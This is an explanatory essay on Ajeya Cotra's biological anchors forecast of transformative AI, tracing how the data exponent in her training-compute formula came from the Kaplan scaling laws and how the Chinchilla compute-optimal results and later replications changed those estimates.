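# Scaling laws in the biological anchors forecast: how compute-optimal training results changed the estimates

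## How biological anchors turns brain size into training compute

The biological anchors report, which Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy released as a draft in 2020, forecasts when artificial intelligence might transform the world economy. Cotra uses quantities from biology, chiefly the processing power of the human brain, to estimate how much computation it would take to train a sufficiently capable AI system, then works out when somebody could afford that much. The estimate depends mostly on a rule for how much training data a model of a given size needs. In 2022, researchers at the AI company DeepMind found that language models need far more data for their size than the earlier work behind Cotra's rule had implied.

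Cotra defines transformative AI as AI with an effect on the world at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021), she described this as tenfold faster growth, with the economy doubling every two and a half years instead of about every 25. She estimates the year in which an AI project could afford the computation to train one "transformative model", a single system that would have such an effect once many copies of it were at work. The single model is a proxy, and she acknowledged to Filan that it could mislead in either direction. A collection of specialised systems might have that effect sooner, and a shortage of suitable data or training environments might delay it even after the computation became affordable.

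Cotra first estimates the computation that training would take with the architectures and algorithms of 2020. She then projects hardware prices, algorithmic progress and companies' willingness to spend, and looks for the year in which companies would pay for that much computation. Better algorithms after 2020 therefore enter only in the second step, where they reduce the 2020 estimate. The median date was about 2050, though Cotra warned in *Draft report on AI timelines*, the note that announced the draft, that the numbers were "very much in flux". *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective from Astral Codex Ten, credits Cotra with foreseeing the AI boom but treats a forecast centred on the 2050s as no longer plausible.

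### Parameters, tokens, loss and scaling laws

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the network makes a prediction or takes an action. An optimisation algorithm then measures the error, called the loss, and adjusts each parameter in the direction that would have reduced it. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, and its loss is high when it assigned a low probability to the token that came next.

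A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's size, its training data and the computation used to train it to the loss or to one another. Most are power laws, so doubling one quantity multiplies another by a fixed factor. A lecturer on MIT OpenCourseWare places them in computer science's old tradition of asking how an algorithm's running time grows with the size of its input. Cotra needs only one kind of scaling law, which gives the number of training examples for a given number of parameters.

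Researchers measure total computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on real numbers, and computing speed in FLOP/s. Because the totals are so large, writers use exponent notation (1e31 is a 1 followed by 31 zeros) and compare them in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten. A difference of 2.5 OOM is a factor of about 300.

### The six anchors

Cotra told Filan that in the 1990s Ray Kurzweil, Marvin Minsky and others estimated the brain's computing power and expected human-level AI at about the time when a computer of that power became cheap. She thinks they left out much of the computation required, because someone with a machine fast enough to run the brain's program would still have to search for that program through training. Her six anchors are competing guesses at how much compute that search would take. The weights and medians below come from the third part of the draft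 *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020).

| Anchor | Basis for the estimate | Uses the scaling law? | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | No | 1e28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Roughly brain-sized model, feedback after seconds or minutes | Yes | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | Model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | Yes | 3e33 | 10% |
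| Neural network, medium horizon | Roughly brain-sized model, feedback after hours or days | Yes | 3e34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Roughly brain-sized model, feedback after months or years | Yes | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | No | 1e41 | 10% |
| None: all six are too low | | | | 10% |

Two of the anchors do not depend on model size. For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplies a brain speed of 1e15 FLOP/s by a billion seconds, which gives 1e24 FLOP. She moves the centre up by 3 OOM, partly because existing systems already train on far more data than a person meets in a lifetime. A market argument then brings it to 1e28. If a transformative model needed no more training compute than AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system of 2019 (about 1e23 FLOP), some company would presumably have trained one. She therefore gives no probability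 to totals below 1e23 and reduced probability up to 1e27, which removes about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's. For the evolution anchor, she multiplies the roughly 1e16 seconds since the first neurons by 1e25 FLOP/s for all the animals alive at a given moment.

The remaining four anchors, with 75% of the weight between them, all use the scaling law. Sources differ on how that 75% is split. A 2022 visual summary by Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, gives the short horizon 15% and the long horizon 20%, while Cotra's own text gives the short horizon 20% and the long horizon 15%. She gives the short horizon more weight because several researchers had told her that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the compute used in training.

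Cotra told Filan that choosing how to weight the anchors was the most subjective part of the exercise. As a check, she kept only the three neural network anchors and weighted them equally. The overall forecast changed little, so it is fair to treat these three as its core.

The genome anchor is a variant of the neural network anchors. It keeps the brain's computing speed but has only 7.5e8 parameters, and it assumes that each training example lasts between one and 32 years of experience. Cotra doubts that anyone could soon build such a model, since it would perform millions of operations per parameter at each step, while ordinary networks perform between one and a hundred. She takes the anchor more seriously as a guess at how much of a normal network's training has to consist of long examples. Because 7.5e8 is close to the size of models that researchers had already trained, the anchor depends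 less than the others on extrapolating the scaling law.

### The formula, term by term

For all four anchors Cotra uses the same expression:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, and P is its number of parameters. A model with P parameters needs K × P^α data points, where K is the data coefficient and α is the data exponent. H, the effective horizon length, is the subjective time that one data point covers. Training compute is the number of data points, times the subjective seconds in each, times the computation per subjective second.

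A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a human processes in one second. Epoch AI, following Cotra, uses reading as an example. People read three or four words a second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words, even if that is a thousandth of a second.

The estimate of F starts from the brain. Joe Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), concluded that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is needed below 10%. The simple argument for the central figure multiplies the brain's roughly 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, the connections between neurons, by about one firing per second and perhaps one to ten FLOP per firing. One objection is that neurons also do a great deal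 of computation that this count leaves out. Cotra, relying on Carlsmith, replies that synapses outnumber neurons by about a thousand to one, so each neuron would have to do about a thousand times as much computation as a synapse to change the estimate much.

Cotra then raises the figure by 1 OOM, to 1e16 FLOP per subjective second. She adds a couple of OOM because human designs tend to lag behind their natural counterparts by that much (she compares cameras with eyes), then subtracts one because a transformative model need not match the whole range of human ability.

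The number of parameters, P, is estimated from F, the FLOP per second needed to run the model. In the usual architectures, each parameter takes part in between 1 and 100 FLOP every time the network processes an input (a forward pass). Cotra expects a model working at human speed to need between 0.1 and 10 forward passes a second, based on the firing rate of synapses, the speed of speech and reading, and human reaction times of 100 to 250 milliseconds. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model that runs on 1e16 FLOP per second would have between 1e13 and 1e17 parameters. The midpoint of that range, on a logarithmic scale, is 1e15. Cotra chooses a lower value because developers would try to use fewer parameters to save on data. She shifts the whole distribution for F down by 1.5 orders of magnitude, which centres the estimate at about 3e14 parameters,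 slightly below the number of synapses in a human brain.

Cotra takes the network's size from the brain and the amount of training data from the scaling law, then assumes that a network of that size with that much training would be good enough. She does not ask what loss a transformative model would have to reach, or how large a network must be to reach it. If a new scaling law assigns more data to each parameter, the formula therefore still contains 3e14 parameters, and the extra data raises the estimate of training compute.

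An error in the brain estimate, by contrast, changes the training compute estimate by nearly twice as many orders of magnitude (OOM). Raising F by 1 OOM also raises P by 1 OOM, which, with an exponent of 0.8, raises the data requirement by 0.8 OOM. The total is 1.8 OOM, which Cotra rounds to 2.

### How long is one data point?

Cotra was least sure of H, the effective horizon, which measures roughly how much experience it takes to see whether a small change to the model helped. A language model that predicts the next word gets this feedback immediately, while a StarCraft program trained only on whether it won has to finish the game first. A student who checks an answer in the back of the book after an hour's work has an effective horizon of an hour. Cotra considers anything from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible, and she splits this range into three pieces of three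 orders of magnitude each. Within each piece the distribution is log-uniform, meaning that every factor of ten is equally likely.

- Short: 1 to 1,000 seconds, with a median of about 32 seconds.
- Medium: 1,000 seconds to a million seconds (1.7 weeks), with a median of about 9 hours.
- Long: a million to a billion seconds (32 years), with a median of about one year.

Cotra gives 8.8 hours as the lower end of the long range. This must be an error, because 8.8 hours is the median of the medium range, and the long range has a median of one year only if its lower end is a million seconds.

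The case for long horizons begins with how slowly machines learn. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on 300 billion tokens, about 3,000 years of human reading, and was still much less useful than a person at nearly any language-based job. Cotra argues that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, and that training would have to produce this ability, since nobody is likely to write such a learning algorithm by hand. Evolution produced it in animals whose generations lasted months or years, so telling which of two models learns better might also take months or years of experience.

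A model may not need to be trained on a horizon as long as the task it will perform. Human overseers can reward behaviour that they expect to be useful later, as adults do when they reward children for doing homework. Developers might train short steps of reasoning and chain them together. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota beat strong players with a training horizon of about two minutes, although a game takes about twenty. Karnofsky's summary for lay readers, *Forecasting transformative AI*, gives the example of a model that can write a good next sentence, which may be able to write a whole essay by doing so repeatedly. He reports that the technical reviewers found this the most contentious part of the analysis, and he thinks it errs towards caution. Cotra puts most weight on the medium range of horizons because she thinks such tricks would shorten a naive horizon of months by 2 or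 3 orders of magnitude. The estimate of total training compute is proportional to the horizon length, H, so it inherits all nine orders of magnitude of uncertainty in H.

### The medians and the data they imply

Cotra's central value for α is about 0.8, with a wide spread around it. She drew on the Kaplan laws, which OpenAI researchers published in January 2020, as her main source for the way data requirements scale. One worked example shows the formula in use. Suppose that a network somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3e9 parameters and 1e11 FLOP per subjective second, is to learn unfamiliar video games as fast as a person does. With H at one hour and K at 1,700, the product 3,600 × 1e11 × 1,700 × (3e9)^0.8 comes to about 2e25 FLOP. At 1e17 FLOP per dollar that is $200 million, which Cotra offers as a reason why nobody had done it. (Her printed line has 1e11 where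 the parameter count belongs, but only 3e9 yields her total.)

Cotra's published medians for training the transformative model are about 1e31 FLOP for the short horizon, 3e34 for the medium and 1e38 for the long. Epoch AI's summary gives 1e32, 3e34 and 1e37, but the two sets probably describe the same distributions. The three anchors differ only in H, whose medians are a factor of a thousand apart, so the FLOP medians should be spaced the same way, at 3e31, 3e34 and 3e37. The short and long figures each fall about halfway between two powers of ten on a log scale, and Cotra appears to have rounded them away from the medium figure, while Epoch AI rounded them towards it.

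Dividing the medium-horizon median by F and H gives about 1e14 data points for 3e14 parameters, or one data point for every three parameters. Plugging K = 1,700 and α = 0.8 into the formula gives about 6.5e14 data points, or two per parameter. The gap may arise because Cotra used probability distributions for K and α rather than single values.

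## Where the report's data exponent of 0.8 came from

To estimate training data from a parameter count, Cotra could draw on one large set of measurements, which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues had published in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* in January 2020, six months before the date on her draft. Kaplan and colleagues thank Cotra for feedback on their work, and one of them, Dario Amodei of OpenAI, was one of the two technical advisers whose discussions with her led to the biological anchors report, though she stresses that its conclusions are her own. Their paper gives more than one rule for how data should grow with model size. The rules nearly agree at a billion parameters but differ by a factor of more than a hundred at the 3e14 parameters of Cotra's transformative model.

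### What Kaplan and colleagues measured

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all large language models, on text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Their models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and their datasets from 22 million to about 23 billion tokens.

To isolate the effect of model size, they trained models of many sizes on the full dataset until they were close to convergence, the point at which more training stops lowering the loss. With that much text, none of the models overfitted, except perhaps the largest. (A model overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training text that do not carry over to new text.) To isolate the effect of data, they took a single model of about 700 million parameters, trained it on subsets of the text, and stopped each run when the loss on unseen text stopped falling. Both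 experiments produced power laws, in which P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens:

Loss with plentiful data = (8.8e13 / P)^0.076

Loss with a large model and scarce data = (5.4e13 / D)^0.095

Because the exponents are so small, doubling the parameters lowers the loss by only about 5%, and doubling the data lowers it by about 6%. Halving the loss would take a model about 9,000 times larger if only size increased, or about 1,500 times as many tokens if only data increased. The large constants depend on how the researchers split text into tokens, and Kaplan and colleagues attach no deeper meaning to them.

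They also measured the lowest loss achievable with a given amount of compute. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters. If a model with P parameters is trained once on each of D tokens, total compute is about 6 × P × D, so with a fixed budget a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens. With the best split between model size and tokens, the loss falls as compute^-0.050, so halving it takes about a million times as much compute.

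### Two exponents from one paper

Kaplan and colleagues fitted a formula for the loss that a model of a given size reaches after a given number of training steps, then looked for the size that gives the lowest loss for a fixed compute budget. They found by direct measurement that the best size grows as compute^0.73, close to the 0.71 that the formula gives. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the number of tokens grows as compute^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should use about five times as many parameters and about twice as much data.

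Cotra's formula needs data as a function of parameters, so compute has to drop out. If P grows as C^0.73, then C grows as P^(1/0.73), and:

D ∝ C^0.27 ∝ P^(0.27/0.73) = P^0.37

On this rule, a model ten times larger needs only 2.3 times the data.

The two loss laws give a different exponent. Suppose a developer wants enough data that a shortage of it does not waste the extra parameters. The loss that the data allows should then keep pace with the loss that the model size allows. Setting the two formulas equal gives:

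(8.8e13 / P)^0.076 = (5.4e13 / D)^0.095, so D ∝ P^(0.076/0.095) = P^0.80

Doubling the data lowers the loss slightly more than doubling the parameters does, so data can grow a little more slowly than model size. Data has to grow by a factor of 1.74 for every doubling of model size and by a factor of 6.3 for every tenfold increase.

Kaplan and colleagues print 0.74 for this ratio, but the two exponents they give just before it yield 0.80. The 0.74 comes from a second fit, in which they estimated the effects of model size and data together in one formula. That fit left the parameter exponent at 0.076 but moved the data exponent from 0.095 to 0.103, and 0.076/0.103 is 0.74. They call such differences very slight, which is fair within their range of model sizes. Their rule of thumb, that a model eight times larger needs about five times the data, is consistent with either value. But when extrapolating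 from a billion parameters to 3e14, the choice between them changes the predicted data requirement by a factor of two.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* also uses its joint formula to estimate the minimum amount of data needed to keep overfitting from raising the loss by 0.02 or more. That is roughly the difference in loss between two training runs that differ only in their random starting point. The minimum is about 5,000 × P^0.74 tokens. For a model with a billion parameters, that is 23 billion tokens, almost exactly the size of the paper's dataset.

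The exponents 0.37 and 0.8 differ so much because they describe different ways of training. Kaplan and colleagues found that the way to reach a given loss with the least compute is to use a large model and stop training when its loss is still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach. They estimate that researchers at the time usually trained to within about 2% of that level. Compared with that practice, stopping early required a model 2.7 times larger but used 65% less compute. Data grows slowly under the 0.37 rule because training stops early. The 0.8 exponent applies to models trained about as far as their size allows.

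### The contradiction at large scale

The formula behind the 0.37 exponent assumes unlimited data, so it leaves out overfitting. Kaplan and colleagues realised that the formula could not hold at every scale, and they discuss the problem in a section of their paper.

To avoid overfitting, data has to grow as P^0.74. In compute-optimal training P grows as C^0.73, so data would have to grow as C^0.54. But a compute-optimal run processes only about C^0.27 tokens, even if it never uses the same text twice. The two predictions for the loss also conflict. If tokens grow as C^0.27, the loss can fall only as C^-0.03 under the data law, but it falls as C^-0.05 under the compute law. At large enough C, the compute law therefore predicts a lower loss than the data law allows.

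Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing point at roughly 1e12 parameters, 1e12 tokens and 10,000 petaflop-days of compute, or just under 1e24 FLOP. They warn that each figure could be off by a factor of ten either way. They conclude that the scaling laws break down at or before this point. They also conjecture that a model at the crossing may have extracted all the reliable information in natural language, in which case its loss would be an estimate of how unpredictable language is.

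In January 2020 the crossing still seemed many orders of magnitude away. Two years later Google had roughly reached it with PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. Lukas Finnveden's *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022) reports that PaLM was trained on 780 billion tokens, close to what the Kaplan laws recommended for a model of that size. Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* estimates PaLM's training compute at about 2.5e24 FLOP.

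Cotra's transformative model has 3e14 parameters, about 300 times as many as a model at the crossing. Extending the 0.37 rule to that size implies that the model needs about 2e12 tokens, while the rule for avoiding overfitting gives 2.6e14, about 140 times as many. By Kaplan and colleagues' own account, the 0.37 rule should fail long before that size, which is a good reason to use a larger exponent for a model the size of a brain. Finnveden reasoned similarly when he extrapolated language model performance. He explains that he used a higher data exponent than the compute-optimal one because the Kaplan laws already implied that data would have to grow faster once training runs became large enough.

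### The distribution Cotra adopted

Cotra gives the exponent α a probability distribution rather than a single value. She develops the distributions for α and K in the second part of her draft and uses them in the formula for the neural network anchors in the third. Finnveden, who rebuilt the neural network anchor in Guesstimate, a spreadsheet program that calculates with probability distributions, describes the distribution for α as normal, with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2.

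The claim that the mean comes from the ratio 0.076/0.095 is an inference. The evidence for it is that the numbers match exactly, Cotra knew the paper from its drafts, and a ratio that allows for overfitting is the right choice at her scale. But 0.8 could equally be Kaplan and colleagues' 0.74, rounded up, or a compromise between 0.74 and evidence that pointed higher. Finnveden first gave the old exponent as 0.7, then used 0.8 in his calculations. A compromise is plausible because Cotra describes the second part of her draft as a review of theoretical and empirical evidence on data requirements, and Epoch AI describes her data requirements similarly.

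The theoretical case favours an exponent of 1. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a later essay on Cotra's framework, bases it partly on bounds from statistical learning theory, which studies when a program that does well on its training examples will also do well on new ones. In the classical bounds, the gap between performance on training examples and on new ones depends on the number of parameters divided by the number of examples, so a network that grows tenfold needs ten times as many examples to keep the gap the same. These are worst-case guarantees, and the Kaplan results suggest that real networks learning from real text can manage with a smaller increase.

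Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that a group working on the same question in 2017 had found the opposite of their result, that data needs to grow faster than model size, which means an exponent above 1. They also warn that they have no solid theory behind their laws, which makes it hard to know when to trust them. They had not tuned their methods for preventing overfitting as they varied model and dataset size, and better methods could have changed the exponents. In 2022, Finnveden wrote that some other evidence had already pointed towards 1 before that year's new scaling law came out.

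Cotra gave a probability of about 16% to an exponent of 1 or more, meaning that data would have to grow at least in proportion to parameters. An exponent of 1 is one standard deviation above her mean, and it is the value DeepMind would report in 2022. She gave about 2% to exponents above 1.2, and less than 2% to exponents as low as 0.37, the value from the Kaplan rule for compute-optimal training, which is more than two standard deviations below her mean.

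### The data coefficient

The data coefficient, K, is harder to estimate. Taken literally, it is the number of data points that a model with one parameter would need, which can't be measured and has little practical use. Researchers can only estimate K by fitting the formula to models of realistic size, and the result depends on the exponent. If α is 0.7 instead of 0.8, for example, K has to be about eight times larger to give the same data requirement at a billion parameters.

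Cotra's formula also has to cover much more than text. Kaplan and colleagues counted tokens, but a data point for the medium-horizon anchor is typically about nine hours of experience, and the formula assumes that the same kind of law holds for both. Kaplan and colleagues did not know which of their results depended on the structure of natural language. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws*, a later analysis on the Alignment Forum, reports that in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, the exponent is similar but the multiplier can vary a lot between environments. A forecaster who does not know what task a transformative model will train on should therefore be very unsure about the formula's multiplier, K.

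Finnveden's version of the model avoids the one-parameter problem by fixing the data requirement at a realistic size. A model with 1e12 parameters needs a median of 10^11.2 data points, or about 160 billion, with a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude. The middle two-thirds of that distribution runs from 5 billion data points to 5 trillion. With α at 0.8, the median implies:

K = 10^11.2 / (10^12)^0.8 = 10^1.6 ≈ 40

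The video game example in Cotra's draft suggests a much larger K. Her total of 2e25 FLOP comes from 1,700 × P^0.8 with 3e9 parameters. With K at 40, the same calculation would give about 5e23 FLOP and a cost of $5 million instead of her $200 million.

Cotra's published medians imply a K between the two values of 40 and 1,700. Dividing the medium-horizon median of 3e34 FLOP by F, the median horizon and (3e14)^0.8 gives a K of about 250, roughly halfway between them on a logarithmic scale. The short- and long-horizon medians give either 80 or 800, depending on whether one uses Cotra's rounding or Epoch AI's, so the medium-horizon figure is more reliable. This is only a rough check, because combining the medians of several distributions need not give the median of the result.

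The rules are easiest to compare by the amount of data each one requires:

| Rule | 1e9 parameters | 1e12 parameters | 3e14 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, compute-optimal training (P^0.37) | 1.8e10 | 2.3e11 | 1.9e12 |
| Kaplan and colleagues, avoiding overfitting (5,000 × P^0.74) | 2.3e10 | 3.8e12 | 2.6e14 |
| Cotra's video game example (1,700 × P^0.8) | 2.7e10 | 6.8e12 | 6.5e14 |
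| Finnveden's median (40 × P^0.8) | 6.3e8 | 1.6e11 | 1.5e13 |

At a billion parameters, about the size of the largest models that Kaplan and colleagues trained, Cotra's 1,700 × P^0.8 is within 20% of their rule for avoiding overfitting. She probably took the data requirement they had measured and expressed it with an exponent of 0.8. Finnveden's median at 1e12 parameters is much closer to the rule for compute-optimal training and may have come from it, though the match could be a coincidence.

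For language, a K of 1,700 is better supported. A K of 40 implies that a model with a billion parameters needs 630 million tokens, which is less than one per parameter and about a thirtieth of what Kaplan and colleagues' measurements indicate. Still, 40 may be a reasonable median for tasks in general, where K could be higher or lower than it is for text.

The two values of K differ by a factor of 43, or 1.6 orders of magnitude (OOM), which is only slightly more than one standard deviation in Finnveden's version. Since training compute is proportional to K, this difference moves all three neural network anchors by 1.6 OOM. Uncertainty about the exponent α contributes less. A model with 3e14 parameters is 2.5 OOM larger than the one at which Finnveden fixes the data requirement, so changing α by one standard deviation (0.2) moves the requirement by 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 OOM. Changing K by one standard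 deviation moves it by 1.5 OOM, so K accounts for about 90% of the variance in the data requirement at that size.

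## What the compute-optimal results found and how well they have held up

For two years after the Kaplan laws came out, developers spent extra compute mainly on bigger models. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion. All three trained on roughly 300 billion tokens. In March 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind argued in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that this was a poor use of compute. They concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, which would put Cotra's data exponent at about 1 instead of 0.8.

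### Three estimates of the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 transformers, ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between model size and data.

The training-curve method used models of up to about 10 billion parameters, with each size trained in four runs of different lengths. The model with the lowest loss was then selected at each of 1,500 levels of compute. In the power laws fitted to these models, parameters and training tokens both grew in proportion to compute^0.50.

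"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" used nine compute budgets between 6e18 and 3e21 FLOP for its fixed-budget method. At each budget, the paper trained models of many sizes, each on as many tokens as the budget allowed. Loss first fell and then rose as model size increased, because very small models lack the capacity to use their text and very large ones see too little of it. The paper fitted a parabola to each budget's results to find the model size with the lowest loss, then fitted a power law across the budgets. The optimal number of parameters grew as compute^0.49 and the optimal number of tokens as compute^0.51.

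They also fitted a single formula to the final losses of all these runs. With P for parameters and D for tokens, it reads:

Loss = E + A / P^m + B / D^n

E is a floor that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. The term with P is the penalty for a model of limited size, and the term with D is the penalty for limited training. With a compute budget of 6 × P × D, a developer can lower one penalty only by raising the other. The loss is lowest where a 1% change in size moves both penalties by the same amount:

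m × A / P^m = n × B / D^n, so D ∝ P^(m/n)

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated m at 0.339 and n at 0.285. With these values, parameters grow as compute^0.46 and tokens as compute^0.54, so data grows slightly faster than model size.

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula also removes the conflict at large scale between the predictions of the two Kaplan exponents, 0.37 and 0.8. Using the least compute to reach a given loss also keeps the formula's two penalties in balance, so one exponent meets both conditions.

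With ten times the compute, a developer following the new rule would raise both parameters and tokens by a factor of about 3.2, whereas the Kaplan rule would raise parameters by 5.5 and tokens by 1.8. Hoffmann and colleagues' table of compute-optimal models gives 20.2 billion tokens for a model with a billion parameters, close to what the Kaplan rules give at that size. The two studies diverge only above the range Kaplan and colleagues measured. For a trillion parameters, the table gives 21.2 trillion tokens and 1.27e26 FLOP, about 90 times the tokens the 0.37 rule would give.

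The trillion-parameter row is an extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments was about 60 times smaller. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that the uncertainty is significant. The paper also gives two slightly different figures for a model the size of GPT-3, 3.7 trillion tokens in the table and 4.2 trillion in the accompanying text.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

Training Gopher took 5.76e23 FLOP. The estimated optimal model size for that budget was 67 billion parameters from the training curves, 63 billion from the lowest-loss points at fixed compute, and 40 billion from the formula. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. That is 20 tokens per parameter, compared with about one for Gopher.

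On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly, against 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a broad collection of language tests, it averaged 65.1% accuracy, against 54.4% for Gopher. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on only four MMLU subjects and four BIG-bench tasks.

The comparison between Chinchilla and Gopher makes the scaling law look slightly better than it should. Chinchilla also had a newer optimiser, a slightly different tokenizer and a different mix of text, and Hoffmann and colleagues say that the optimiser alone improved the loss. Chinchilla's training set was also four times larger, and so more likely to contain some of the test material. They therefore put less weight on the language modelling benchmarks, where Chinchilla also did better. Even so, gains of this size from a model a quarter as large are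 hard to explain unless Gopher was too big for the compute used to train it. The comparison gives much less evidence about the exponent, because all three methods recommended a far smaller model than Gopher.

### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues thought that the learning rate schedule had contributed to the Kaplan exponent. The learning rate sets how far the optimiser moves the parameters at each step. Developers usually raise it gradually at the start of training (warmup) and lower it towards the end (decay). Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for every model, with a decay lasting about 130 billion tokens, and took the loss partway through a run as the loss of a shorter run. A run planned to be short would have lowered its learning rate sooner and ended with a lower loss, so their method made training on little data look less effective than it was.

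Two studies tested the idea in 2024, and neither found much support for it. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) recreated the main features of Kaplan and colleagues' set-up and corrected them one at a time. They analysed more than 900 training runs of models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two collections of web text, OpenWebText2 and RefinedWeb. The middle columns of the table give the exponent a, where the best parameter count grows as compute^a.

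| Set-up, each correction added to the last | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan-style training | 0.86 | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten warmup for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Match decay to each run's length | 0.57 | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune the optimiser for each size, with no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

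The starting values are higher than the familiar 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues first measured 0.88. They lowered it to 0.73 by estimating how much compute their runs would have needed with smaller batches (a batch is the text the model processes before each adjustment to its weights).

The last layer of a language model turns its internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out of both the parameter count and the compute. The omission understates the total by only about 10% in a large model, but by about 90% in the smallest models in Porian and colleagues' set. On a plot of model size against compute, this moves small models down and left by the same factor and barely moves large ones, so a line drawn through the points is steeper than the true one.

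Warmup distorted the small runs in another way. Kaplan and colleagues warmed up every model for 3,000 steps, which at their batch size is about 1.57 billion tokens. At several of the smaller compute budgets, the best token count is lower than that, so the models had to train longer than was efficient just to finish warmup. Past that point the best token count grew slowly, and nearly all the extra compute appeared to be best used on larger models. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters.

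Batch size was a related problem because, with about half a million tokens in each batch, the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps. When Porian and colleagues chose the batch size, learning rate and one other optimiser setting separately for each model size, the exponent fell to about 0.5. When extrapolated to Chinchilla's compute, their law gives a model within 15% of Chinchilla's size.

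Counting the last layer's compute closes 40 to 50% of the gap in the exponent, changing the warmup closes about 30%, and tuning the optimiser closes most of the rest. These shares would probably change somewhat if the corrections came in a different order. Matching the learning-rate decay to each run moved the exponent by only 0.03, and the final runs reached 0.5 with no decay at all. Decay still lowers the loss, so it is still worth using. The published 0.73 already included Kaplan and colleagues' correction for batch size. When Porian and colleagues kept their tuned optimiser but restored the old warmup and the old way of counting compute, they got 0.72, so those two choices are enough to explain the published figure.

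Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute more of the discrepancy to parameter counting. They used Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula, in which parameters grow as roughly compute^0.5, to simulate training curves for 20 models ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, the range Kaplan and colleagues had covered. They then counted parameters as Kaplan and colleagues had, leaving out the embedding layers that translate between tokens and the network's internal numbers. A power law fitted to those curves had an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used in the formula. Embeddings grow in proportion to a network's width and the rest of the network grows roughly with the cube of its width, so leaving out embeddings distorts the count much more in small models than in large ones.

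Pearce and Song also trained five real models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. They got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Switching from Kaplan and colleagues' learning rate schedule to Hoffmann and colleagues' raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation implies that it should have fallen.

In both accounts, counting is the largest single cause and decay is a minor one. Only Porian and colleagues examined warmup. Their estimates of how much each cause contributed deserve more weight because they trained models at about the scale of the original experiments, with roughly a thousand times the compute that Pearce and Song used. However, they tuned the optimiser only for runs of 20 tokens per parameter, which could have favoured the answer they got, although their checks suggest that the effect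 is small.

All of these distortions shrink as models grow. The last layer becomes a negligible part of the network, a fixed warmup becomes short relative to the run, and the loss depends less on careful tuning. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.73 was a fair description of small models measured in a particular way, but extrapolating it to larger models led to errors.

### Replications and corrections

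Hoffmann and colleagues also made a mistake in fitting their formula. With its published constants, the formula gives an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, while the other two methods give about 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues repeated the fit for Epoch AI in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They did not have DeepMind's data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from a scatter plot in the published PDF, reading each model's size and compute from the position of its point and the loss from its colour.

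In Besiroglu and colleagues' fit, parameters grow as compute^0.51, and the recommended ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, and their fitting program stopped before it found the best constants, as one of the lead authors later confirmed. The early stop also explains why their confidence interval for the exponent was so narrow, at 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that justifying that interval would have taken about 600,000 training runs. Rounding in the published constants added another error.

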